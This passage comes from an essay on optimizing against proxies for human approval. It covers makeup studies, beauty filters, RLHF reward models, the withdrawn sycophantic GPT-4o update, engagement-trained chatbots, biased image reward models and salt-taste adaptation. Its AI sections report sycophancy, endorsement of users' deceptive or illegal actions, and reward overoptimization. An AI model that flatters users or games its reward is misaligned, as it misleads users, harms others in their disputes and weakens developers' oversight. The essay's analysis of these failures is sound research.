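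Russell found an increase in contrast of about this size, from 0.12 to 0.16, when 12 white women put on makeup for a night out. The sex difference is small without makeup. If contrast follows a normal distribution, a random woman has more contrast than a random man of the same ethnic group about two times in three, rising to about nine times in ten when she wears makeup.

By editing an androgynous face, Russell showed that contrast affects which sex a face appears to be. The face looked female with darker eyes and lips and male with lighter ones, but lightening or darkening the whole picture made no difference. In a 2003 study, Russell had found that darkening the eyes and lips made women's faces more attractive, while lightening them made men's faces more attractive.

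Contrast matters less in unedited faces. It correlated with how feminine the women looked at 0.31. After Russell controlled for skin lightness and ethnicity, the correlation fell to 0.24, which could be due to chance. East Asian men in the sample had more contrast on average (0.150) than white women (0.123). So contrast is a useful cue to sex only if people compare a face with others from the same ethnic group, which probably takes some learning.

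### Looking younger

Porcheron, Mauger and Russell (2013), in *Aspects of Facial Contrast Decrease with Age*, measured 289 French women aged 20 to 69. Older women had less contrast around the eyebrows (a correlation of −0.50 with age), and their lips were less red compared with the surrounding skin (−0.29).

The researchers then made a high-contrast and a low-contrast version of 30 faces. When people saw both versions side by side, they picked the high-contrast one as younger 93% of the time. When they saw one face at a time and guessed its age, their guesses were only 1.1 to 1.3 years lower for the high-contrast versions. The second result is a better guide to what makeup can do, because people usually see a face without an unedited version beside it. For comparison, the researchers cite another study in which digitally removing wrinkles made women in their sixties look 3.6 years younger.

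Porcheron, Mauger and colleagues (2017), in *Facial Contrast Is a Cross-Cultural Cue for Perceiving Age*, added Chinese, Latin American and black South African women and found broadly similar declines in contrast with age. French and Chinese viewers both judged high-contrast faces to be younger. But older Chinese women had darker lips relative to their skin than younger Chinese women did, so dark lipstick doesn't imitate every feature of a young face. Chanel, which sells makeup, employed some of the researchers in both studies.

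### Redness and even skin

Makeup also reddens the lips and cheeks and evens out the skin. The 2013 paper cites an experiment in which people made women's lips redder when asked to make the faces more feminine and attractive. The 2017 paper cites studies in which digitally evening out skin color made women look younger.

Makeup may make men more attractive partly by making their skin look more even. *Makeup increases attractiveness in male faces* (2022) reports that subtle makeup made 16 of 20 men look more attractive, though the average effect was small. If makeup worked only by increasing the contrast between facial features and skin, which is typically higher in women, it should have made the men less attractive.

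Foundation may not reliably make young skin look better, however. In *Miscalibrations in judgements of attractiveness with cosmetics*, Jones, Kramer and Ward (2014) showed people small patches of young women's cheeks. Bare skin scored 4.06 out of 7 and made-up skin 3.51, though only 12 people rated each set.

### Exaggerated face shapes

Makeup mostly changes a face's coloring, but researchers can also exaggerate its shape. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, compared a blend of attractive women's faces with the average of the whole sample, then exaggerated the differences. For example, if the average eye were 30 millimeters wide and the attractive blend's were 32, increasing that difference by half would make the eye 33. Viewers found the exaggerated face more attractive than the blend, and Japanese and white viewers preferred changes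 in the same direction.

Four years later, Perrett, Lee and colleagues (1998), in *Effects of sexual dimorphism on facial attractiveness*, tested whether exaggerating the differences between the sexes makes both more attractive. Making women's faces more feminine did make them more attractive, as the researchers had predicted, but people also preferred men's faces with a more feminine shape. More masculine faces looked more dominant, but also colder and less honest. A more recent study, described in PsyPost's *New attractiveness research reveals surprising preference for femininity in men's faces*, found no group that preferred masculine faces, by culture or by sexual orientation.

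These experiments show what people prefer when a researcher changes one trait of a face, but that trait may explain little of the difference in attractiveness between real people. *Facial attractiveness and preference of sexual dimorphism* compared five populations and found that neither a face's measured femininity or masculinity nor its closeness to the average predicted its attractiveness well.

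### How much makeup helps

In *Cosmetics as a Feature of the Extended Human Phenotype* (2011), Etcoff, Stock and colleagues photographed 25 women bare-faced and in three makeup looks of increasing contrast, which they called natural, professional and glamorous. Makeup raised attractiveness ratings by about 0.65 points on a seven-point scale, whether people saw the face for a quarter of a second or for as long as they liked.

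More makeup did not always help. When people had unlimited time, the glamorous look added 0.68 points, less than the 0.76 added by the professional look. The glamorous look also made women seem slightly less trustworthy than no makeup did.

The team, which included staff of the cosmetics maker Procter & Gamble, concluded that makeup can turn a face into a supernormal stimulus. The ratings only weakly support this. Made-up faces averaged about 3.8 out of 7, which hardly suggests a stronger response than any natural face gets.

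Jones and Kramer (2016), in *Facial Cosmetics and Attractiveness*, compared the effect of makeup with the differences between women. They rated two sets of professionally made-up faces and set the results beside an earlier study of students who did their own makeup:

| Women | Who applied the makeup | Rating without | Rating with | Variation due to makeup | Variation due to differences between women |
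|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 students | Themselves | 2.87 | 3.12 | 2% | 69% |
| 33 models in YouTube tutorials | Professionals | 3.23 | 4.39 | 33% | 45% |
| 45 supermodels | Professionals | 3.67 | 4.53 | 25% | 43% |

The students' result is probably closest to everyday makeup, because few people have a makeup artist do their makeup every day. The supermodels' result is the least reliable, because their made-up pictures came from professional photo shoots with different lighting.

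In both professional sets, women who scored lower without makeup gained more from it. Makeup seems to have changed the women's order rather than narrowed the gap between them. The published margins of error imply that the tutorial models' scores were about as spread out with makeup as without, and that the supermodels' scores were more spread out with it. When the order changes, women near the bottom mostly move up and women near the top mostly move down, which is enough to explain the larger gains among low scorers.

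### Guessing what other people like

In a 2014 study, Jones and colleagues photographed 44 young women before and after they put on makeup for a night out. Software blended the two pictures so viewers could adjust the makeup from none (0%) to the full amount (100%), and somewhat beyond in both directions. The viewers, 22 men and 22 women, chose the version of each face they found most attractive, as well as the versions they thought women and men in general would prefer.

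On average, viewers preferred faces with about 60% of the makeup. They guessed that women would want about 75% and men about 80%. In fact, the men wanted slightly less than the women. The researchers call this pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately hold one view but believe that most others hold a different one.

If the women who wore the makeup shared these beliefs, they were choosing their look based on a mistaken idea of what men like. A woman who becomes more skilled at producing the look she thinks men want will then get closer to 80% and further from the 60% they actually like. An AI system trained against an inaccurate reward model has the same problem.

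A rough calculation shows how much of makeup's benefit the mistake could waste. Suppose the gain in attractiveness is proportional to x(120 − x), where x is the amount of makeup as a percentage of the full amount. The gain peaks at 3,600 units when x is 60 and falls to 2,000 when x is 100, so women wearing the full amount get 56% of the possible benefit. The 44 students in the table appear to be the same women. If so, their gain of 0.25 points could have been about 0.45 with less makeup.

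The study has some problems. Its pictures ranged from −50% to 150%, so careless answers would average 50% and make people seem to want less makeup than they do, but this can't easily explain why people gave higher answers for others than for themselves. The women may also have applied their makeup for a dark club rather than a photograph. A later study, *Who's Behind the Makeup?*, found that heavy makeup was more attractive than light.

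A food company can correct a mistaken model of what people like by giving them the product and asking how much they like it. Someone wearing eyeliner is less likely to get an honest score from friends. Cosmetics companies could easily run such tests, but a company that earns more when people use more makeup has little reason to tell them to use less.

### Culture, status and self-expression

If makeup works by exaggerating evolved cues, it should have similar effects on viewers in different cultures. *Cosmetic enhancement as social signaling*, a 2026 study in China and the United Kingdom, found that makeup fairly consistently made faces look more attractive and younger. Its effects on how competent, dominant and trustworthy people looked varied more with the viewer's nationality, the ethnicity of the face and the amount of makeup. This suggests that the character traits people infer from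 makeup depend largely on convention.

Evidence suggests that learning also affects judgments of beauty. In Perrett's 1998 study, British and Japanese people both preferred feminine women's faces, but the preference was stronger when they judged faces from their own population. Some customs are the opposite of what the proposed cues would predict. Aristocratic women in medieval Japan removed their eyebrows and blackened their teeth, although eyebrow contrast was the strongest sign of youth in the French study.

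Status is another possible motive, since Jones and Kramer cite findings that makeup makes women look more prestigious and better paid. They also report that women cite anxiety about their looks and a wish to fit in among their reasons. Other people enjoy makeup as self-expression, and someone who wears blue lipstick probably isn't trying to get the highest average attractiveness rating. Evolved responses may explain why some kinds of makeup tend to look good, but they don't explain why Western societies expect makeup mainly of women.

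### When everyone wears makeup

Some of the benefits of looking good depend on looking better than someone else. Suppose two equally qualified women apply for a job worth $1,000 to each, and makeup costs $20. If only one wears it, her chance of getting the job rises from 50% to 55%, which is worth $50. If both wear it, their chances return to 50% and each has spent $20. Neither gains by stopping alone, because she would save $20 but lose $50.

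In such a contest, each sale gives other people a reason to buy, so a company can profit from makeup that leaves its customers collectively worse off. The students' results fit this fairly well. The makeup they applied themselves raised their average attractiveness a little, but the differences between students were so much larger that the makeup would have done little to change their ranking. Professional makeup can change the ranking more, which may favor people who can afford it.

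Makeup is partly a contest, but people can also enjoy wearing it or looking at it, and one person's enjoyment doesn't cancel another's. Nobody seems to have measured how the benefits compare with the time and money everyone spends.

### Beauty filters

Beauty filters are programs that smooth skin, slim faces or add makeup in photographs and live video. They can change a face far more than makeup can and cost almost nothing to use. Image generators trained on human preferences can create an entirely new face. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (2026) cites a British survey in which about 90% of young women said they filter or edit their photos before posting.

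Filters could also make people's standards of beauty more alike. *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?*, a 2026 study of young people in China, argues that filters turn beauty into a set of adjustable numbers and spread a narrow ideal of thin, pale and youthful faces.

Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, tested whether seeing altered pictures changes what looks normal. People saw celebrity faces that were strongly blurred, strongly sharpened or unedited, then tried to pick the original from two pictures. Their choices shifted toward the kind of picture they had seen earlier, even when the test showed a different celebrity. The effect appeared after five minutes but, oddly, not after three seconds. It also occurred when the first faces were upside down, which suggests a general adjustment of vision. The researchers found no substantial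 evidence that people had stored the filtered look in their memory of faces, so the experiment gives little support for the idea that filters permanently raise standards.

The evidence on anxiety is mostly correlational. The Chinese study surveyed people twice and reports that appearance anxiety and behavior such as filter use each predicted later increases in the other. This is better evidence than a single survey, but another factor, such as teasing at school, could still cause both. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a 2026 review, includes research that surveyed 780 users of AI beauty filters once each, which can't show whether filters make people unhappy with their faces or unhappy people use more filters. A trial that randomly assigned regular users to give up filters for a few months would be more informative.

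*Influence of Social Media Filters on Plastic Surgery* (2025) describes patients who ask surgeons to make them look like their filtered selfies, a standard they can't meet with makeup. Surgeons see only people who come to them, so we can't tell from their reports how common this is.

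## Chatbots, advertisements and images trained on human approval

Developers often train chatbots and image generators to produce whatever a reward model scores highly, and they train the reward model on people's choices. These products are therefore direct examples of the problem of optimizing against a reward model, while soft drinks and teddy bears are only analogies.

### From pairs of answers to a score

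Developers fit the reward model to choices between pairs of answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. Most use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by one point, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, 88%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so a high score means that people would prefer that answer to the alternatives, which may all be bad.

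Developers then train the system against these scores, and researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An unrestricted search might find strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original system. They maximize

average score − KL / β

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's probabilities of giving each answer have moved from the original ones. Developers can push the system harder toward high scores by choosing a larger β, which reduces the penalty for this movement. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(β × score).

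### When training increases agreement

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the original system agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. If the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction, training will make the system more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users when this is unwarranted.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how fast this happens. When optimization is weak, any behavior grows by about β times its covariance with the reward, measured across the original system's answers. For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward, where p is how often the behavior originally occurs. Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1, or 0.24:

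| β | Agreement predicted by the covariance | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 52.4% |
| 1 | 64% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 88% | 83.1% |

In the search over 100 candidates, the covariance between the score and the buyer's true interest determined whether the search helped or hurt the buyer. Here the covariance is between the score and a bad habit, so a positive value is harmful. A system that is confident about the facts is harder to corrupt. If the original had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise this to just 2.7%.

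Under stronger optimization, one type of answer can become more common even if its average score is lower. Suppose half of the original answers agree with the user and half correct the user. Every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the rest score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so weak training (β = 0.1) slightly lowers their share, from 50% to 49.6%. Stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 64%, because the few top-scoring answers gain so much weight.

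Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who rate the answers. A rater may prefer an answer that seems supportive, or may share the user's mistake. The researchers suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, though they did not test this.

Researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement. They took many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the system's reply, and generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made the system more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest, so optimizing for approval increased truthfulness more often than it reduced it.

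### Too much optimization

In the example with 100 candidates, searching harder either kept helping or kept hurting, but with real reward models it tends to help first and hurt later. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimized systems to score well on those. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the systems drifted further from their original versions.

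For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score fits the curve

gain = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of KL, and a and b depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1, and the gain returns to zero at ln d = a/b. If the curve holds that far, a system that drifts until its KL is about 7.4 times the best value loses everything it had gained.

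Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, so it may help mainly by stopping the system from drifting too far. Training directly on people's choices, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits systems trained this way.

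*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines "overoptimization" as the stage at which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. A developer without a gold score can't easily tell when that stage begins.

### ChatGPT's thumbs-up update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

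The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Automated evaluations of the update looked good before launch. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns. It finished the release on April 25 and started undoing it on April 28.

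New Coke also won its tests and then failed with the public, but customers' loyalty to the old brand makes that failure harder to interpret. OpenAI's case is more clearly a failure of the score. It is still weak evidence about thumbs-up data in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it wanted a flattering chatbot, so the search seems to have been adversarial in effect but not by intent.

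### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that rewrites their text, and has trained the model behind it to write ads that people click on. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they improved the tool in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They collected past ads that had run with the same picture and audience but different wording, and marked the version with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on these pairs and then optimized the writing model against it, with penalties for drift and length.

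In early 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model, called AdLlama, or one that only imitated good examples. Over ten weeks, AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks per thousand views. Given the published margin of error, the increase could be between about 1% and 13%. Advertisers also created 18.5% more versions of their ads with AdLlama, which suggests that they liked its writing.

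Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. A purchase is itself only a proxy for whether the buyer was glad of it. The experiment measured neither purchases nor buyers' satisfaction. It therefore shows that such training can change what people do, but not whether it exploits them, because an ad that described a bookstore more clearly would also get more clicks.

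### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

The start-up Chai runs an app where people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters. In 2023, its researchers openly set out to make the chatbots more engaging (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). They trained reward models on what users did after each message, then used best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot generates several possible replies, here four, and sends the one the reward model scores highest.

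In the main experiment, each version got its own group of new users for 30 days. The results compare each reward model with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that prolonged conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so even two measures of engagement can favor different products. The changes are relative, so if 10% of users would normally have been active on day 30, about 13% would have been active with the best version.

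In other tests, the best reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%, while those trained on users' star ratings lengthened them by less than 10%. This fits the distinction between liking and wanting. But 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, so the ratings may have contained little information. The paper is also rough, with an "X" in several places where a number should be.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who kept chatting were enjoying themselves. Many probably were, but the researchers did not ask whether users slept less, saw friends less or wished they had stopped sooner.

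### Images that drift toward nudity

Image generators turn random noise into a picture. One way to improve the picture is to keep adjusting the noise until a reward model gives the result a higher score. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, did this with several widely used reward models and three generators, using innocuous requests such as a photo of a woman holding a cellphone.

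The worst results came from PickScore, which its developers trained on the choices of people who typed requests into a website and picked their favorite result. Optimizing against it raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. In some examples, people lost their clothes and struck sexual poses, although nobody had asked for either.

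Makeup exaggerates a few cues of an attractive face, but this search can change anything in the picture. Sexual interest is an evolved response that plausibly influenced the score. But the website's users may have wanted sexual pictures more often than most people do, so PickScore may reflect their habits rather than a general human taste.

Other changes are harder to attribute to evolved taste. When the researchers started from pictures of non-White people and gave a neutral description such as "a photo of a doctor", optimizing against a reward model called HPS made the person look White in 89% of the pictures. They sorted the faces by race with software based on CLIP, which was also one of the reward models they tested, so the exact percentage may be off. But HPS also ranked White faces highest for unflattering descriptions such as "dishonest", which suggests that its score has a general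 bias toward White faces rather than being a measure of how well the picture fits the description.

Training on approval can also reward work that is pleasant but shallow. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that it pushes AI writing toward stock emotions and familiar styles. They paired ten prize-winning short stories with GPT-4o stories on the same themes. Readers generally enjoyed the AI stories more. But readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged writing picked the AI story as kitschier 85% of the time, compared with 32% for those who defined it as bad art. The study did not include a model without approval training, so it can't show that the training was the cause.

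### What flattery does to users

The best evidence of harm from sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. For example, if people endorsed 40% of users' actions, the models would endorse about 60%.

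In one case, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The Decoder reports that the top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a friend, which could explain some of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. Even one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. The study's 2025 preprint suggests this happened because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

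People nevertheless trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by ratings or return visits would probably pick the one that gave worse advice. The experiments measured what people intended to do, and some people may have apologized anyway. As with the Pug, part of the harm falls on someone who has no say in the choice, here the other person in the quarrel.

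Evidence about longer use is weaker. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi et al., 2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 people in which those who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may use chatbots more in the first place. The paper also cites reviews of trials in which chatbots built for therapy seemed to reduce depression and anxiety, which suggests that long conversations with a machine aren't bad in themselves.

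### Do people really prefer flattery?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, cast doubt on the simple story that people teach AI to flatter them. They examined three large collections of human choices and checked whether the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which it was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less so:

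| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and some of it is reasonable because users are often right. The result in the last column is more worrying for Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions. This may be because people are worse judges when they wrote the question, but the collections also differ in many other ways.

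A small preference can still matter if training amplifies it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied AI raters, which developers sometimes use in place of people. They had an AI write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and some of these instructions rewarded validating the user's views. A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The researchers had chosen values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values had mixed results.

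Sycophancy can appear without a reward model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to imitate answers rewritten in a warmer style. This raised their error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 when users stated a false belief. Three of the models, when trained instead on cold, direct answers, did about as well as before or better. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the problem.

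### How newer models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which now have successors. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near zero. Ordinary users would see different rates because the test messages were unusually tempting.

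The range suggests that commercial AI doesn't have to be very sycophantic. But the measure doesn't penalize a model for disputing true claims, so a model that disagreed with every user would get a perfect score. The models also gave in more often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34% of the time on average) than to those who seemed open to it (14%), although the first group may need correction more.

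### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of one point exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing, so agreement stays at its original 40% however strongly the developers optimize the chatbot. The researchers prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained system less than any other way of preventing an increase.

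To apply the penalty, developers need software that can detect when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can support a claim implicitly, for example by leaving out objections. The software will make mistakes, and a system trained against it may learn to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own version, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

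OpenAI changed its launch process. It promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back an update that behaves badly, even when A/B tests look good. This relies on people noticing problems that the scores don't show, as some OpenAI testers did in April.

### Measuring what happens later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer a mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone they like is losing interest. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be fair. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, but a rater who sees one answer at a time has no reason to mark it down.

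One proposal is to ask volunteers, days or weeks after a conversation, whether they regret a decision or have made progress toward a goal. Developers could then train the system to prefer whole conversations that turned out well. This is expensive, and it is hard to work out which of a hundred messages made the difference. Training a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation would be cheaper, but that model would be another proxy that the system could learn to exploit.

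Regret is also a risky measure, because a user may feel none after a chatbot convinces them that a quarrel was all the other person's fault. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to others. That is a better safeguard here, but it will rarely be possible to survey the other person.

### The paternalism objection

Critics could reply that adults are entitled to a friendly chatbot, and that a company that trains its product to resist their wishes is imposing its own idea of a good life. Companies could also use follow-up surveys as an excuse to collect intimate data.

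Anderson and colleagues answer that the mode should be optional. Users would choose whether they want an assistant that does as asked, one that thinks a problem through with them or one that challenges them. The assistant would explain its disagreements briefly, and users could overrule it. They admit that default settings and labels would still steer people.

This is a good answer to the charge of coercion, but it limits how much the mode can achieve. People who trust the flattery have little reason to choose the challenging version, so it will mainly reach those who already suspect they are being flattered. The charge of coercion is also much weaker for facts than for values. Telling someone that Canberra is Australia's capital doesn't override their choices, and they may need that fact to make a choice.

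### How AI differs from food testing

An AI search can be far faster than taste testing. Moskowitz's team needed thousands of tastings to choose a Dr Pepper recipe, while Chai's software could compare four replies every time a user sent a message. Speed also makes mistakes easier to reverse. OpenAI's rollback took about a day once it began.

A chatbot can also adapt to each person, whereas everyone who buys a can of soda gets the same recipe. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can favor agreement with people on both sides of an issue, so the same chatbot could tell each person in a quarrel that they are right.

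A taster reports their own liking, while a reward model predicts other people's and can be wrong. Users apparently did like the flattering GPT-4o update, so predicting their approval perfectly would not have prevented that failure. The drift toward White faces looks more like a reward model's error, which developers could catch by showing the pictures to new raters.

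## Lowering salt and sugar: how far tastes can change

Unlike a fixed reward model, people's tastes can change with what they eat. If people who eat less salt come to prefer less salt, a company's taste panel partly measures the effect of earlier recipes. The company might also be able to make its food healthier without customers enjoying it less in the long run.

### Learning to like less salt

The Arctic explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson lived with Inuit groups who didn't salt their food. He craved salt at first, but within a few months he found salted food unpalatable, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Taste and Flavor Roles of Sodium in Foods* (2010).

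In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman had a small group of young adults follow low-sodium diets for five months while a control group ate as usual. The amount of salt that people liked best in soup and crackers fell in the diet group but not in the control group. The Institute of Medicine puts the dieters' sodium reduction at 30% to 50%, while *The Influence of Taste Liking on the Consumption of Nutrient Rich and Nutrient Poor Foods* puts it at 24%.

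*Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (Blais et al., 1986) followed people on a low-sodium diet for a year and let them salt cream soup to taste. The level they chose fell from 0.72% salt at the start to 0.33% after 24 weeks. It was about the same at 13, 24 and 52 weeks, so tastes seem to adjust within about three months and then hold steady while the diet lasts. The change probably reverses when people return to salty food, since a 1986 trial found that people on a high-salt diet came to prefer more salt, but it is unclear how long that takes.

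In *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage*, Beauchamp and colleagues (1987) tested whether people replace missing salt themselves, as smokers do when their cigarettes deliver less nicotine. For ten weeks, the researchers roughly halved the sodium in the food of 11 students who ate all their meals at a research center, and secretly weighed the saltshakers. The students replaced less than 20% of the sodium removed, probably because salt on the surface of food tastes stronger than salt mixed into it.

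### Sweetness is harder to shift

In *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity* (2016), Wise and colleagues asked one group to replace 40% of their calories from simple sugars with other food for three months. By the third month, this group rated vanilla puddings about 40% sweeter than a control group did, but rated them no more or less pleasant than before.

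It is a bit puzzling that the trial found no shift in the dieters' preferences toward less sugary pudding. If sweetness is roughly proportional to the amount of sugar, someone who finds a pudding 40% sweeter could get the old level of sweetness from 29% less sugar. Either the dieters had come to enjoy a stronger sweetness, or the trial missed a shift in what they liked, which could easily have happened because only 13 people completed the main part of the low-sugar diet.

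In *The Sweet Tooth Trial*, Čad, Mars and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 180 Dutch adults. For six months, they supplied about half of each person's food and varied how much of it was sweet, whether from sugar, sweeteners or fruit. They told participants that the study was about color, taste and texture, and only 9% guessed its purpose.

| Diet | Share of supplied food that was sweet | Planned share of calories from sweet food | Actual share |
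|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 10–15% | 14.3% |
| Regular | 35% | 25–30% | 20.7% |
| High | 80% | 40–45% | 27.0% |

Participants rated lemonades, custards and cakes at five levels of sweetness. The diets made no significant difference to which levels people liked, how much they ate or what they weighed. When the trial ended, all three groups went back to getting around 20% of their calories from sweet food.

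The diets differed less than the researchers had planned, which weakens the result. Still, the low group cut its share of calories from sweet food by about 30%, similar in size to the changes in the salt trials. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the trial changed how often people ate sweet food, not how sweet it was. People in the low group ate ordinary chocolate less often, whereas people on a low-salt diet eat soup that is less salty.

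A 2024 trial by Mah and colleagues was closer to the salt experiments: it gave people less-sweet soft drinks for six months. Čad and colleagues report that the level of sweetness people liked best did not change. Exposure may still have had a small effect. According to *Taste Plasticity in Nutrition and Health*, Americans who kept drinking full-sugar drinks grew to like the least sweet drinks less, while those who had switched did not. Mexican participants showed no such difference.

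The Sweet Tooth trial received money from the American Beverage Association, Unilever and a sweetener trade group, among others. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle featured it as her "industry-funded study of the week" (Nestle, 2026, *Industry-funded study of the week*). The companies' advice was not binding, an independent committee oversaw the work, and the researchers had published their plan in advance. The result is still worth taking into account, though the funding is a reason to want a replication.

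Salt and sweetness may differ because newborns like sweetness but are indifferent to salt or reject it, so a liking for salt may depend more on experience. Another possible explanation is that most savory food contains salt, so a low-salt diet changes nearly every meal, while people can cut down on sweets without changing the taste of other foods. No trial seems to have distinguished between these explanations.

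### Tastes formed in infancy

Babies begin to prefer salty water to plain water at around four to six months, perhaps because their taste cells mature or because they have started to eat salty food. In a Dutch trial described by the Institute of Medicine, researchers randomly assigned babies to a low or normal sodium diet for their first six months. Fifteen years later, the low-sodium group had lower blood pressure. This could mean they had learned to like less salt, but nobody measured their tastes. Manufacturers took the added salt out of most American baby food decades ago, but there are no data on whether the children who ate it grew up to prefer less salt.

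A 2024 study found that British people whose first 1,000 days fell under postwar sugar rationing had lower rates of diabetes and high blood pressure decades later. The study suggested that they had acquired a lifelong preference for less sweetness, but this explanation is speculative. Another study, cited by Čad and colleagues, found no link between babies' exposure to sweetness and their liking for it up to the age of one. Early experience could well matter more than adult diet, but nobody has run the trials needed to show it.

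### Why small cuts go unnoticed

Whether someone notices a change in taste depends on its size relative to the starting level. The smallest change people can reliably detect, called the difference threshold, is about 10% for tastes in water and may be closer to 20% in food. However, companies have reported that customers noticed much smaller cuts in some products.

Suppose a bakery sells bread with 1.20 grams of salt per 100 grams and cuts the salt by 5% every six months:

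| Number of cuts | Salt, grams per 100 g | Share of starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.14 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 77% |
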